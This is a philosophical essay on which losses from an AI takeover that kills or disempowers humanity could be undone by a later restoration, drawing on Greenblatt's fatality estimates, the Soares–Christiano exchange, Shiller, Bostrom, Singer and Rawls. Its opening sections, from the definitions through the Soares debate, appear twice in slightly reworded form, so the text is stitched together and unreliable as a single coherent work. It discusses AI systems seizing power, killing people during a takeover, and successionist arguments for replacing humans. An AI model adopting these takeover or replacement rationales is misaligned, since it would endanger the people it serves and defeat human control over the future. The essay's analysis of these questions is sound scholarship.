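# Losses from an AI takeover that a later restoration of humans could not undo

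## What an AI takeover destroys and what a restoration could bring back

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems gain effectively all power over the future without humanity's consent. This might kill everyone. Unlike extinction by asteroid, it would leave behind machines, perhaps with a full record of human genetics and culture, that might one day bring humans back. People who agree on every fact about the takeover can still disagree about how much of the loss that would undo, because this is mostly an ethical question.

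Suppose that AI systems which already run most factories, laboratories and armies seize control of the rest. Some people die in the fighting. The others die over the next twenty years, as the machines cover the land with industry and heat the oceans beyond what humans can survive. A woman halfway through compiling a dictionary of her grandmother's language dies, along with her two small children. For four hundred years there are no humans. Then the machines, or machines they built, grow ten thousand babies from stored genomes, bring them up in a habitat with a copy of the old libraries, and tell them where they came from.

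After an AI takeover, the machines that hold power are humanity's *successors*. A *succession* is the replacement of humans by AI systems as the beings who shape the future. It can also happen without a takeover, if humans agree to it or lose their place gradually. A *restoration* is any later act by which the successors bring humans back, and the *residual loss* is whatever stays lost after it.

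Most obviously, the takeover destroyed lives, taking from billions of people the years they would otherwise have had. It also cut off projects and relationships, among them the dictionary and the family. And it ended humanity's *authorship*, its ability to shape its own future through its own choices. For four centuries no human had a say in anything, and the ten thousand children may not have one either.

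### What the successors might supply

Making new people is probably the easiest part of a restoration. *Re-creation* means making human beings, for instance from stored genomes, who are not the people who died. Even a baby with the dictionary-maker's exact genes would be a different person, just as an identical twin is.

A genome doesn't contain a language, so the successors would also have to teach the people they made a culture, using books, films and recordings. They might do this badly, or they might keep the archive and never make any people.

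*Revival* is more ambitious because it would bring back the very people who died, for instance from preserved brains. Whether this is possible at all depends partly on what makes someone the same person over time.

Finally, the successors might hand over power. *Return of control* means giving restored humans authority over their own affairs and future, which re-creation or revival does not guarantee. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses both its influence over the long-run course of civilization and any realistic means of regaining it. People in that condition may survive and even prosper. Humanity could therefore return with the children in the habitat and still be disempowered. The paper also holds that delegating decisions to AI is not yet disempowerment, since humans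 may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Those conditions are also a fair test of whether control has returned, and a council of restored humans that the successors can overrule at will would fail it.

The table sets these four things against the three losses.

| What the successors supply | Lives of those who died | Projects and relationships | Authorship |
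|---|---|---|---|
| New humans (re-creation) | Disputed: the dead stay dead, but some hold that new happy lives make up for theirs | Not restored | Not restored |
| Human culture, from records | Not restored | Disputed: other people might finish some of the work | Not restored |
| The same people (revival) | Disputed: it may be impossible, or may produce only copies | Disputed: the people return, but not the world they were working in | Not restored |
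| Power over human affairs (return of control) | Not restored | Not restored | Disputed: humans choose again, but only after a gap, and by the successors' leave |

No cell in the table is an unqualified yes. Combining the rows does help, since a revived dictionary-maker with her notes and her children has more to resume than any one row suggests. But even if a restoration supplied all four, something in every column would still be open to dispute.

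### Plans for bringing humanity back

People have worked out plans for re-creating humans in some detail, mostly with other catastrophes in mind. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon*, propose burying data and human DNA on the Moon so that the next civilization on Earth can rebuild *Homo sapiens*. If humans die out but complex life survives, they expect another intelligent species to take about 100 million years to evolve. Erosion and plate tectonics would destroy most records on Earth by then, but a small disc buried a few metres deep in lunar soil might last.

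The proposed archive could be as small as about 100 gigabytes. One human genome takes up about 700 megabytes, and because people's DNA is 99.9% alike, the archive could store thousands more as lists of differences from the first. It would include DNA from hundreds of people, to guard against inbreeding. The proposal also calls for long recordings of ordinary life and of how people raise children, on the ground that someone who grows up without culture, as feral children do, is not truly human.

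The harder part is persuading the finders to bring humans back. They would have to believe that doing so is safe, that humans wanted it, that it benefits the finders, and that it is a fair exchange, in which humanity provides its science and a warning about whatever killed it and gets its species back in return. The finders could also take the data and do nothing. Turchin and Denkenberger expect only limited value even from a successful restoration. The re-created humans might be few and might not last, and since the finders could already settle the galaxy themselves, adding humans would probably contribute much less value than having one civilization in the first place. Here Turchin and Denkenberger measure the loss by whether *some* civilization flourishes. Someone who cares about which people lived, or who governs them, would measure it differently.

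This plan does not assume that the finder is an AI that wiped humanity out. Turchin and Denkenberger reason that any catastrophe mild enough for a new species to evolve afterwards must have come before humanity built its own advanced AI. After an AI takeover, much of the engineering would be unnecessary, because the successors would probably hold the archives from the start and nobody would need to draw a beacon on the Moon. They might still be unwilling to bring humans back.

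A physical archive of roughly this kind exists. University of Southampton's *Human genome stored on ‘everlasting’ memory crystal* (2024) describes a disc, as durable as fused quartz, that holds a full human genome. The university's scientists stored it in a salt cave at Hallstatt in Austria, and they hope it could serve as a blueprint for bringing humanity back from extinction. Because the finder might be another species or a machine, they engraved the disc with a visual key showing the chemical elements, the four bases of DNA, and how genes fit into a chromosome and a chromosome into a cell. According to the announcement, nobody can yet make a human being from genetic information alone. The nearest precedent it cites is a synthetic bacterium from 2010.

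The same hope appears in debates about AI as a reason to worry less. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks such debates into chains of argument, records two speakers who held that AI-led missions could carry human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule, preserving something of humanity even if humanity on Earth ends. This claim is modest, because the capsule would not restore anyone unless someone later opened it and chose to use the DNA.

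Some backup plans rely on surviving humans rather than a later restoration. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb, 2022) also proposes an archive on the Moon, containing books, films, research and the genomes of known species, and updated by laser link from Earth. Human settlers already living off Earth when disaster strikes would use the record to rebuild. Billions might still have died, but there would be no interval without humans, and nobody else would decide whether to bring them back.

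### Saved brains, and what counts as death

The AI risk researcher Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI indifferent to humans would kill them all, because it could put the energy of the sun and the biosphere to other uses and because people left alone might build a rival AI. Paul Christiano, who also researches AI risk, replied that sparing humanity would take between a billionth and a trillionth of such an AI's resources, so even a very weak preference about humans would decide whether it spared them. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people nearer to 50% than to 99%.

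Soares granted part of this, writing that it was plausible that an AI would save human brain states and sell them to alien trading partners. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans, but he would not count it as survival if the AI then replaced humanity with an optimized imitation. Later in the thread, he told a different commenter that he saw no plausible continuation of humanity that did not pass through something he counted "pretty squarely" as death. He allowed that alien restorations and other exotic afterlives were possible, but pointed out that most people profess belief in an afterlife and still warn their friends of lethal dangers without adding a caveat about heaven.

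## What an AI takeover destroys and what a restoration could bring back

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems gain effectively all power over the future without humanity's consent. This might kill everyone. Unlike after extinction by asteroid, the machines would remain, perhaps with a full record of human genetics and culture, and might one day bring humans back. People who agree on every fact about the takeover can still disagree about how much of the loss this would undo, because that is mostly an ethical question.

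Suppose that AI systems which already run most factories, laboratories and armies seize control of the rest. Some people die in the fighting, and the others die over the next twenty years as the machines cover the land with industry and heat the oceans beyond what humans can survive. One of the dead is a woman halfway through compiling a dictionary of her grandmother's language. Her two small children die with her. For four hundred years there are no humans. Then the machines, or machines they built, grow ten thousand babies from stored genomes, bring them up in a habitat with a copy of the old libraries, and tell them where they came from.

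In a *succession*, AI systems replace humans as the beings who shape the future. This can happen through a takeover, but humans might also agree to it or lose their place gradually. The AI systems that hold power afterwards are humanity's *successors*. A *restoration* is any later act by which the successors bring humans back, and the *residual loss* is whatever stays lost after it.

Most obviously, the takeover destroyed lives, depriving billions of people of the years they would otherwise have had. It also cut off projects and relationships, among them the dictionary and the family. And it ended humanity's *authorship*, its shaping of its own future through its own choices. For four centuries no human had a say in anything, and the ten thousand children may not have one either.

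### What the successors might supply

*Re-creation* means making human beings, for instance from stored genomes, who are not the people who died. It is probably the easiest part of a restoration. A baby with the dictionary-maker's exact genes would still be a different person, just as an identical twin is.

A genome contains no language, so the successors would also have to supply a culture from books, films and recordings, which they might do badly. They could also keep the archive without ever using it to create people.

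*Revival* is more ambitious because it would bring back the actual people who died, for instance from preserved brains. Whether this is possible depends partly on what makes someone the same person over time.

Finally, the successors might hand over power. This *return of control* would give restored humans authority over their own affairs and future, which re-creation or revival alone does not guarantee. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses both its influence over the long-run course of civilization and any realistic means of regaining it. People in that condition may survive and even prosper. With the children in the habitat, humanity could therefore exist again but still be disempowered. According to the same paper, delegating decisions to AI is not yet disempowerment,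 since humans may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Those conditions are also a fair test of whether control has returned, and a council of restored humans that the successors can overrule at will would not meet them.

The table sets these four things against the three losses.

| What the successors supply | Lives of those who died | Projects and relationships | Authorship |
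|---|---|---|---|
| New humans (re-creation) | Disputed: the dead stay dead, but some hold that new happy lives make up for theirs | Not restored | Not restored |
| Human culture, from records | Not restored | Disputed: other people might finish some of the work | Not restored |
| The same people (revival) | Disputed: it may be impossible, or may produce only copies | Disputed: the people return, but not the world they were working in | Not restored |
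| Power over human affairs (return of control) | Not restored | Not restored | Disputed: humans choose again, but only after a gap, and by the successors' leave |

No cell in the table is a plain yes. Combining rows would restore more than any one row suggests, since a revived dictionary-maker who also had her notes and her children could resume more of what she had before. But even a restoration that supplied all four would leave every column partly open to dispute.

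### Plans for bringing humanity back

People have planned in some detail how humans could be re-created, mostly after catastrophes other than an AI takeover. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity’s Data on the Moon*, propose burying data and human DNA on the Moon so that the next civilization on Earth can rebuild *Homo sapiens*. They expect that if humans die out but complex life survives, another intelligent species would take about 100 million years to evolve. Erosion and plate tectonics would destroy most records on Earth by then, but a small disc buried a few metres deep in lunar soil might last.

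The proposed archive would need at least about 100 gigabytes. One human genome takes up about 700 megabytes, and because people are 99.9% genetically alike, the archive could record thousands more as lists of differences. It would include DNA from hundreds of people to guard against inbreeding. The proposal also calls for preserving culture, on the ground that someone who grows up without any, as feral children do, is not truly human. The archive should therefore include long recordings of ordinary life and of how people raise children.

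Persuading the finders is harder. They would have to believe that humans are safe to bring back, that humans wanted this, that it benefits the finders, and that the bargain is fair, with humanity giving its science and a warning about whatever killed it in exchange for being brought back. The finders could also take the data and do nothing. Turchin and Denkenberger expect only a modest benefit even if humans are re-created, since they might be few and might not last. And because the finders could already settle the galaxy themselves, adding humans would probably contribute much less value than having one civilization in the first place. That judgement measures the loss by whether *some* civilization flourishes. Someone who cares about which people lived, or who governs them, would measure it differently.

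Turchin and Denkenberger reason that any catastrophe mild enough for a new species to evolve afterwards must have come before humanity built its own advanced AI, so the finder imagined in this plan is not an AI that wiped humanity out. An AI takeover would make much of the plan's engineering unnecessary, because the successors would probably hold the archives from the start and nobody would need to draw a beacon on the Moon. It would still be uncertain whether the successors would be willing to restore humans.

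A physical archive of roughly this kind exists. University of Southampton's *Human genome stored on ‘everlasting’ memory crystal* (2024) describes a disc, as durable as fused quartz, on which the university's scientists wrote a full human genome. They placed it in a salt cave at Hallstatt, Austria, and hope it could serve as a blueprint for bringing humanity back from extinction. Because the finder might be another species or a machine, they engraved a visual key showing the chemical elements, the four bases of DNA, and how genes fit into a chromosome and a chromosome into a cell. According to the announcement, nobody can yet make a human being from genetic information alone, and the nearest precedent it gives is a synthetic bacterium from 2010.

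The same hope appears in debates about AI as a reason to worry less. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks such debates into chains of argument, records two speakers who held that AI could reduce the risk of extinction by spreading life. One idea is that AI-led missions could carry human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule, preserving something of humanity even if people on Earth die out. This is a modest claim, because the DNA would not restore anyone unless someone opened the capsule and decided to use it.

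Some backup plans rely on surviving humans rather than a later restoration. In *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity*, Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb (2022) also propose an archive on the Moon, with books, films, research and the genomes of known species, kept up to date by a laser link from Earth. Human settlers already living off Earth when disaster strikes would use the record to rebuild. Billions might still have died, but there would be no period without humans, and nobody else would decide whether to let them return.

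### Saved brains, and what counts as death

Two well-known researchers on AI risk have argued online about whether an AI that took over would kill everyone. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI indifferent to humans would, because it could put the energy of the sun and the biosphere to other uses and because people left alone might build a rival AI. Paul Christiano replied that sparing humanity would take between a billionth and a trillionth of such an AI's resources, so even a very weak preference about humans would decide whether it spared them. He put the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover nearer to 50% than to 99%.

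Soares granted part of this. He thought it plausible that an AI would save human brain states and sell them to alien trading partners, and moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans. But he would not count the result as survival if the AI then built an optimized imitation of humanity in their place. He later told another commenter that he saw no plausible continuation of humanity that did not pass through something he counted "pretty squarely" as death. He allowed that alien restorations and other exotic afterlives were possible, but pointed out that most people profess belief in an afterlife and still warn their friends of lethal dangers without adding a caveat about heaven.

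This is a good defence of how to word a warning, but it leaves open what a person revived by the aliens would have lost. Another commenter in the thread did not count it as killing if an AI froze everyone's brains and revived the people later. Soares said he cared little about the choice between an alien zoo and oblivion compared with who gets to use the resources of the reachable universe, and for what. By that measure, even a perfect revival would not undo most of the loss.

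### How many people a takeover would kill

Restoration matters most if a takeover is likely to kill everyone, which is disputed. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, about 50% of the people then alive would die, averaging over the possible outcomes, and that the chance of human extinction is about 25%. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

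The largest part of the extinction risk, about 15 percentage points, comes from industrial expansion that makes Earth unlivable. AIs with no reason to keep humans alive would let this happen. But keeping them alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to do so, either because they care slightly themselves or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, would compensate them. He puts the chance that a small motive would not be enough at roughly one in five, for instance because rival AIs are racing and cannot coordinate. A deliberate wish to kill humans adds about 4 points, and killing during the takeover, to win or to stay in power, adds about 5. In the 75% of cases where humanity survives, he expects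 around 35% of people to die anyway, which brings the expected share of people who die across all cases to about half.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that an AI that cares slightly about humans won't necessarily set aside a small share of its resources for them. Someone who values a peach at five dollars and an apple at five cents doesn't fill 1% of his pantry with apples, but buys only peaches. An AI with a faint liking for humans might similarly prefer an extra galaxy. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up a little when the decision comes up. He said humans often show this, and that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepted that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare anyone. The estimate therefore depends more on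 an AI's motives than on the resources needed to keep humans alive, which both sides agree are tiny in relative terms.

That makes the opening scenario puzzling. Its successors let everyone die and later wanted humans back, although keeping some alive throughout would have taken almost none of their resources. The causes of death that Redwood Research lists suggest how this could happen. AIs whose power was insecure might kill people as a threat, then act on a mild fondness for humans once they felt secure. AIs in an industrial race might each be unable to delay without falling behind, even if all of them would have liked to. Or aliens might want humans back and offer the AIs something in return.

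If the successors did bring humans back, Greenblatt's 25% estimate for extinction would not need revising. By his definition, extinction has occurred if the takeover causes every human to be dead within 300 years. Later births would not change that, and he explicitly excludes any humans whom the AI later simulates or otherwise creates and who are not really downstream of people living now. Humans grown from stored genomes are a less clear case than simulated strangers because their DNA comes from people who once lived, but in this scenario everyone would have been dead for centuries before they were born.

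Greenblatt's definition of death lets more kinds of revival count as giving a life back. An AI could scan someone's brain and run it on a computer, and he would not call that death if the person consented or would be fine with it on reflection. He does count it as death when an AI rewires a living person into someone with wildly different preferences. By that standard, successors who brought back the dictionary-maker but edited her to approve of the takeover would not have given her life back.

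### Killing and dying out

A takeover could also end humanity without killing anyone. Machines could hold all the power while people live comfortably and have fewer and fewer children, until the last person dies of old age. The commenter who did not count frozen and revived brains as killings also did not count cases in which an AI lets everyone live a normal lifespan but does not continue human civilization. Some people would accept an ending like this. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that certain "AI successionists", who favour letting AIs succeed humanity, explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but are open to future digital species replacing humanity as we know it.

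Dying out in this way cuts no life short. The dictionary-maker finishes her dictionary and sees her children grow up. Successors who later wanted to make amends would have no massacre to undo. But the language has no next generation of speakers, and no one is left to inherit any science or religion that people had expected to hand on. And if humans never agreed to give up power, they have lost authorship as completely as if the machines had shot them. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how this could happen without any single disaster, as authority passes to AI systems and human agency wears away until there is no realistic way to restore it.

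Consent makes a difference here. Greenblatt does not call it extinction if well-informed humans decide to cease existing when they could have gone on. A humanity that chose its own end would still have decided its own future, though one generation may not have the right to make that choice for all the generations that might have followed.

The successors might never learn to make a human being from a file, or might never want to. But suppose they can and do, with complete archives and real goodwill. It is harder to say what would be missing from the best possible restoration than to find fault with a failed one.

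## The view that restoring humanity would repair nearly all of the loss

On the *total view*, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, no matter who has it. On this view, the ten thousand children in the habitat could begin to repair almost all of the loss. If their descendants fill the world again and live as well and as long as the people who would otherwise have lived, nearly all the well-being that the takeover removed will exist after all, though different people will have it.

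This is a fairly natural way to think about people who are not yet born, though it sounds callous about the dead. Almost everyone who would have lived in the next million years had not been conceived when the machines took over, and small changes in who meets whom change who is born. Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, points out that this makes duties to the future hard to explain. Most people think it wrong to wreck the climate for a small gain today, yet the people who would suffer most might owe their existence to that choice, and so could hardly complain that it left them worse off. Shiller doesn't commit to one explanation of why it is wrong. A supporter of the total view can simply say that the future should contain as much well-being as possible, no matter which people have it. By the same reasoning, the takeover robbed no particular unborn person, and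 the happy people whom the successors create are as good as the ones who would have come instead.

### The loss in life-years

A takeover that kills everyone removes the rest of the lives of everyone now alive, as well as the lives of everyone who would have been born later. A full restoration supplies the later lives, except for any missing because of the gap before it. The remaining loss is therefore the well-being that the people killed would have had, plus whatever else is lost because of the gap.

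This estimate counts every year of an ordinary good life equally. About 8.3 billion people with some 45 years left each would lose roughly 370 billion life-years (3.7 × 10¹¹). If ten billion people at a time would have lived over the next million years, the whole future would hold 10¹⁶ life-years, and the deaths would remove about 0.004% of them.

The loss from the interval depends on what eventually ends the human future. If that future must end on a fixed date, a gap of 1,000 years removes 1,000 years of life for ten billion people, or 10¹³ life-years, which is 0.1% of the total. (This includes the years the dead would have lived, since they would have made up most of the population when the gap began.) If the future instead starts later but lasts just as long, no later lives are lost, and the loss falls back to the 0.004%.

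Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which draws on United Nations projections, gives a world population of 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026. The projections reach ten billion around 2058 and show the population shrinking by 2084, so a steady ten billion for a million years is only a convenient round number.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes each person has 40 years left to live. He subtracts the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. This is slightly too low, because life expectancy at birth includes people who die as children. According to GeoRank's *Life expectancy*, someone aged 31 can expect to live to 78, which leaves 47 years. Using 40 gives a loss of 330 billion life-years and using 47 gives 390 billion, so the choice hardly matters.

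Better medicine could make the deaths a larger loss. Bostrom calculates that people who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life would live about 1,400 years on average. If each person killed in the takeover lost that many years, the deaths would remove 1.2 × 10¹³ life-years, which is slightly more than the thousand-year gap removes but still only 0.12% of the future's life-years.

The length of the future makes a much bigger difference.

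| Length of the future | Life-years, at ten billion people | Share lost through the deaths | Share lost through a 1,000-year gap with a fixed end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 10¹³ | 3.7% | 100% |
| 10,000 years | 10¹⁴ | 0.37% | 10% |
| 1 million years | 10¹⁶ | 0.004% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion years | 10¹⁹ | 0.000004% | 0.0001% |

If humanity would have lasted only another century without the takeover, the deaths it caused would make up more than a third of the total loss. The view that restoration would repair nearly all of the loss therefore depends on the assumption that humans would otherwise have lasted a very long time.

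People who hold this view must also count distant well-being at close to full weight. If someone values each year 1% less than the year before it, a restoration that starts in 1,000 years is worth about a twenty-thousandth of one that starts today, so it would repair almost none of the loss. Most utilitarians reject such discounting, arguing that a toothache in the year 3000 is as bad as one today.

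### What a full restoration requires

If ten thousand children grew into a population of ten billion at 1% a year, it would take almost 1,400 years. With a fixed end date, that slow start would mean about 1.3 × 10¹³ fewer life-years, a larger loss than the thousand-year gap itself. If the successors never let the habitat grow, ten thousand people over a million years would have 10¹⁰ life-years in total. That is a millionth of the original future, and far less than the deaths alone took away.

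On the total view, restoring a small human population that never grew would repair little of the loss. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can keep themselves alive but can never rebuild the population. A classical total utilitarian would call this better than extinction if the survivors' lives are good. Finneron-Burns suspects that most of us would ask what the point was. But the utilitarian can agree that nearly everything has been lost, because two good lives are only slightly better than none. The same reasoning applies to a permanent colony of ten thousand people.

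The quality of the restored lives also matters. If they went 1% worse on average than the lives they replaced, the loss over a million years would be 10¹⁴ life-years, about 270 times the loss from all the deaths. A supporter of the total view who had to bargain with the successors should therefore concentrate on how the new humans will live and put little effort into the past. On this view, whether those humans govern themselves would matter only through its effect on someone's well-being.

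### Why delay ranks far below permanent loss

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the best-known version of this reasoning, though it is about slow technological progress rather than takeovers. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10²³ humans could live there at once. On these figures, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives.

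Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk should take priority over speed. By existential risk he meant the danger of something that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically affect would last years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

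A takeover followed by a full restoration is a delay of this kind, with deaths added. Consider two policies. The first is certain to lead to a takeover that kills everyone, followed by a full restoration after 1,000 years. The second avoids the takeover but carries a 1% chance of permanent extinction with nothing to follow. On the million-year figures, the first loses 0.1% of the future and the second loses 1% on average, so a consistent supporter of the total view would choose the first policy. Many people will take this as a reason to doubt the view.

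In practice, restoration would not be guaranteed. If the successors had an even chance of bringing humans back, the expected loss would be about half the future's value, and a supporter of the total view would work as hard as anyone to prevent the takeover.

Bostrom's numbers also imply that a restoration confined to Earth might achieve little. If the successors return the Earth to ten billion humans and keep the rest of the supercluster, humanity will have one ten-trillionth of the population the stars could have supported. On this scale, it makes sense that Nate Soares cared little about the choice between an alien zoo and oblivion. Almost all of the loss or gain depends on what the successors do with everything else.

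None of this requires anyone to think that pleasure is all that matters. Bostrom observes that well-being can include meaningful relationships, noble character and the appreciation of beauty. His conclusion holds so long as one person's good does not count for less because many others are also doing well, and a good does not count for less because it comes later. A supporter of the total view can mourn the dictionary and the family as real goods, and expect the restored population to have dictionaries and families of its own. (Some critics object that this ignores history, but that is a separate dispute.)

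### Successors good enough to make restoration unnecessary

If the successors are conscious and live well, their well-being counts too, and the four hundred years without humans may have been excellent. The calculation so far has left this out by treating those years as having no value.

Shiller goes further, arguing that once people can create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, the decent thing for humanity to do is to let itself die out and leave them the resources. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with every morally relevant feature of natural ones, including consciousness, love and creativity, and that it will be comparatively easy to leave out ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy. Most people accept that we should not greatly harm future generations for a small benefit to ourselves. Shiller finds no good way to separate this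 from a duty to benefit them greatly when that requires little sacrifice from us. Humans need farmland, energy and space that might support these artificial beings instead.

He does not defend a takeover, and he says his proposal does not justify suicide or forcing the change on people who oppose it. Under his proposal, humanity would end because people had artificial progeny instead of children, or because the population shrank over generations. The last humans would live comfortably in the company of the artificial beings.

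Shiller's argument still weakens the hope of a restoration. Suppose a takeover has killed everyone, and the successors must decide whether a fertile continent should support a billion humans or a larger number of happier artificial beings. If the total view is right, they should choose the artificial beings. To the objection that humans add diversity to the world, Shiller replies that a token number in small communities would be enough. His argument might therefore support restoring no more than the ten thousand children.

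One could even deny that humanity had ended. Finneron-Burns notes that humanity could continue without any humans if "humanity" means a set of capacities, such as reasoning, art and science, rather than a species.

Shiller's case differs from a takeover, though, because his artificial beings live well as a result of people designing them to. After a takeover, the successors would be whatever AI systems managed to seize power, and nobody would have chosen them for the quality of their lives. They may feel nothing at all, in which case even a galaxy full of them would contain no well-being.

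Paul Christiano warned in 2018 against assuming that such successors would be good. Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, as parents are for their children, but Christiano thought it just as accurate to compare AI systems to companies. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximizing some goal distantly derived from profit, and it is far from obvious that this would be worth anything. He also distinguished an AI whose own welfare matters from one that wants good things to happen, so people could owe an AI decent treatment and still have every reason not to give it control of the universe.

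When Christiano made himself guess, he said that an AI pursuing its own aims might recover about a quarter of the value that humanity would lose by failing to align it, though more thought could move his estimate to zero or above 90%. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, which quotes him, is more hopeful and argues that the common picture of such an AI as a "paperclip maximizer" is a stereotype. But a range as wide as Christiano's is reason enough not to count on AI successors to create value. If they created none, a large human restoration would be worth nearly everything on the total view, but if they created a great deal, it might be a waste of land.

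### Replacing one person with another

Suppose the successors painlessly kill the dictionary-maker, who had 45 good years ahead of her, and create a stranger who will have 80 years just as good. This adds 35 good years to total well-being, so if only the total matters, they have improved the world.

Critics who raise the replaceability objection say that the total view treats people as containers for well-being, so killing one person does no lasting harm if another takes their place with the same well-being. This implication is worse at a larger scale. Over a million years, an extra 374,000 people alive at any one time would add as many life-years as the deaths of all 8.3 billion people removed, and on the total view that would make up for the loss.

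A utilitarian can answer that the successors would seldom face this choice. They could create the stranger and also leave the dictionary-maker alone, which gives 125 life-years instead of 80. Keeping humans alive would take so few of the successors' resources that, on the total view, the killing is wrong because it wastes a great deal of well-being for almost no gain. This reply is good in practice, but it makes the wrong of killing her depend on there being room for both people. It would fail on a planet so crowded that one person could be created only if another died.

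Utilitarians also give indirect reasons against killing. Killing terrifies people who think they may be next, and it leaves others grieving. Agents who allowed themselves to kill whenever they expected a better replacement would often misjudge the replacement or deceive themselves. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued on such grounds that people should follow firm moral rules in daily life, even if someone who could calculate consequences perfectly might sometimes do better by breaking them.

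Some of these reasons apply well to the takeover. People who spent twenty years watching the oceans heat would have lived in dread, and on the total view all of that dread counts as a loss. But a sudden takeover that killed everyone in their sleep would leave nobody to be afraid or to mourn, so the indirect case against killing one person could be stronger, per victim, than the indirect case against killing everybody. The worry about rules is less affected, because successors who think it acceptable to kill a population and replace it may do so again, and the children in the habitat would have good reason to fear them.

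Peter Singer looked for a more direct reason in *Practical Ethics* (1979). He used preference utilitarianism, which judges acts by how far they satisfy preferences rather than by how much happiness they produce. Singer was willing to consider that a sentient animal with no sense of its own future might be replaceable by another just as happy. A being that sees itself as existing over time is different because it has wishes about its future. The dictionary-maker wants to finish her book and see her children grow up. Killing her thwarts those wishes, and satisfying a stranger's wishes does not fulfil them.

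It is hard to accept this and also think that restoration repairs nearly everything. If the stranger's satisfied preferences count as a gain, then enough of them can outweigh the ones that the killing thwarted, and the dictionary-maker is still replaceable, though it takes more satisfied preferences to make up for the loss. To avoid this result, Singer later explored the idea of a moral ledger, in which creating a preference counts as a debit and satisfying it only cancels the debit. But then a new life can never be better than neutral, and since everyone dies with some wishes unmet, even a very happy new life would be slightly bad. Singer recognized this problem and was not satisfied with the ledger. If the ledger were right, the million years of restored humanity would be worth nothing, so a supporter of restoration cannot use this version of Singer's protection for persons. Singer later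 adopted hedonistic utilitarianism, on which happiness matters rather than the satisfaction of preferences, and the case against replacing people then rests mainly on the indirect reasons.

One can also keep the total view for ranking outcomes and add a separate moral rule against killing, which is roughly what Shiller does in refusing to endorse force. The takeover would then be a monstrous crime, but the rule concerns what the machines were permitted to do. It doesn't add to the losses that remain after they bring humans back. Someone who thinks the dictionary-maker's death is still a loss four hundred years later, and not only a crime, needs a different account of what makes outcomes good or bad.

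### The separateness of persons

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), attributed the problem to how utilitarians add up well-being. It can be sensible to endure an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because the person who has the pain also gets the benefit. Rawls objected that utilitarians extend this reasoning from one life to the whole of society, as though a single person lived all the lives in turn. Since no one does, the dictionary-maker gets no benefit from the life of the child in the habitat, however wonderful it may be.

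A utilitarian can agree that the new lives do not compensate the dead, because the total view implies only that the world contains as much good as before. Nearly everyone sometimes trades one person's good against another's. A rescuer who can reach either one drowning swimmer or five will usually go to the five, without thinking that their survival compensates the one who drowns.

But all six swimmers already exist, and each will lose something if the rescuer goes the other way. Before the successors thawed a genome, no child existed to be rescued. If they had left it frozen, nobody would have missed out on a life, whereas the dictionary-maker did lose hers. The total view values a year of life equally whether it goes to an existing person or a newly created one, and most people who reject its verdict on restoration reject it for that reason.

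## The view that the deaths of existing people are the main lasting loss

On a *person-affecting view*, what matters is how particular people fare, so creating new happy people does not make up for harm to others. The takeover harmed the dictionary-maker, her children and everyone else alive at the time, and the ten thousand babies in the habitat help none of them. The 370 billion life-years lost through the deaths are nearly the whole loss on this view, although a total utilitarian can treat them as negligible compared with a million-year future. Re-creation restores none of those years. Only revival could help the dead, if that is possible at all.

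### Why death harms the person who dies

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death cannot harm us, because while we exist we are not dead, and once we are dead we no longer exist. In his 1970 essay "Death", Thomas Nagel replied that something can be bad for a person even if he never feels it, as when a man's friends betray him behind his back and he never finds out. On Nagel's *deprivation account*, death is bad for us because it takes away the good things that more life would have contained. We measure the harm by comparing the life that ended with the life the person would have had if she had not died then.

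The account explains why Keats's death at 25 seems tragic and Tolstoy's at 82 does not, since Keats had far more to lose. But it also seems to imply that a newborn's death is worse than the death of anyone older, which Jeff McMahan thought was a mistake. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he asks readers to imagine being 20 and having a disease that will kill them within five years. A treatment would give them 60 more good years but erase their memories and completely change their character. Many people would hesitate, even though refusing would mean living 55 fewer years. McMahan thinks this is because we care about our own future partly because of our psychological ties to the person who will live it.

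He therefore measures the harm of death by the victim's *time-relative interest* in staying alive. This is the value of the future she loses, discounted if memory, character and intention would have connected her only weakly to her later self. A baby's long future is discounted because the baby has hardly any of these connections to it.

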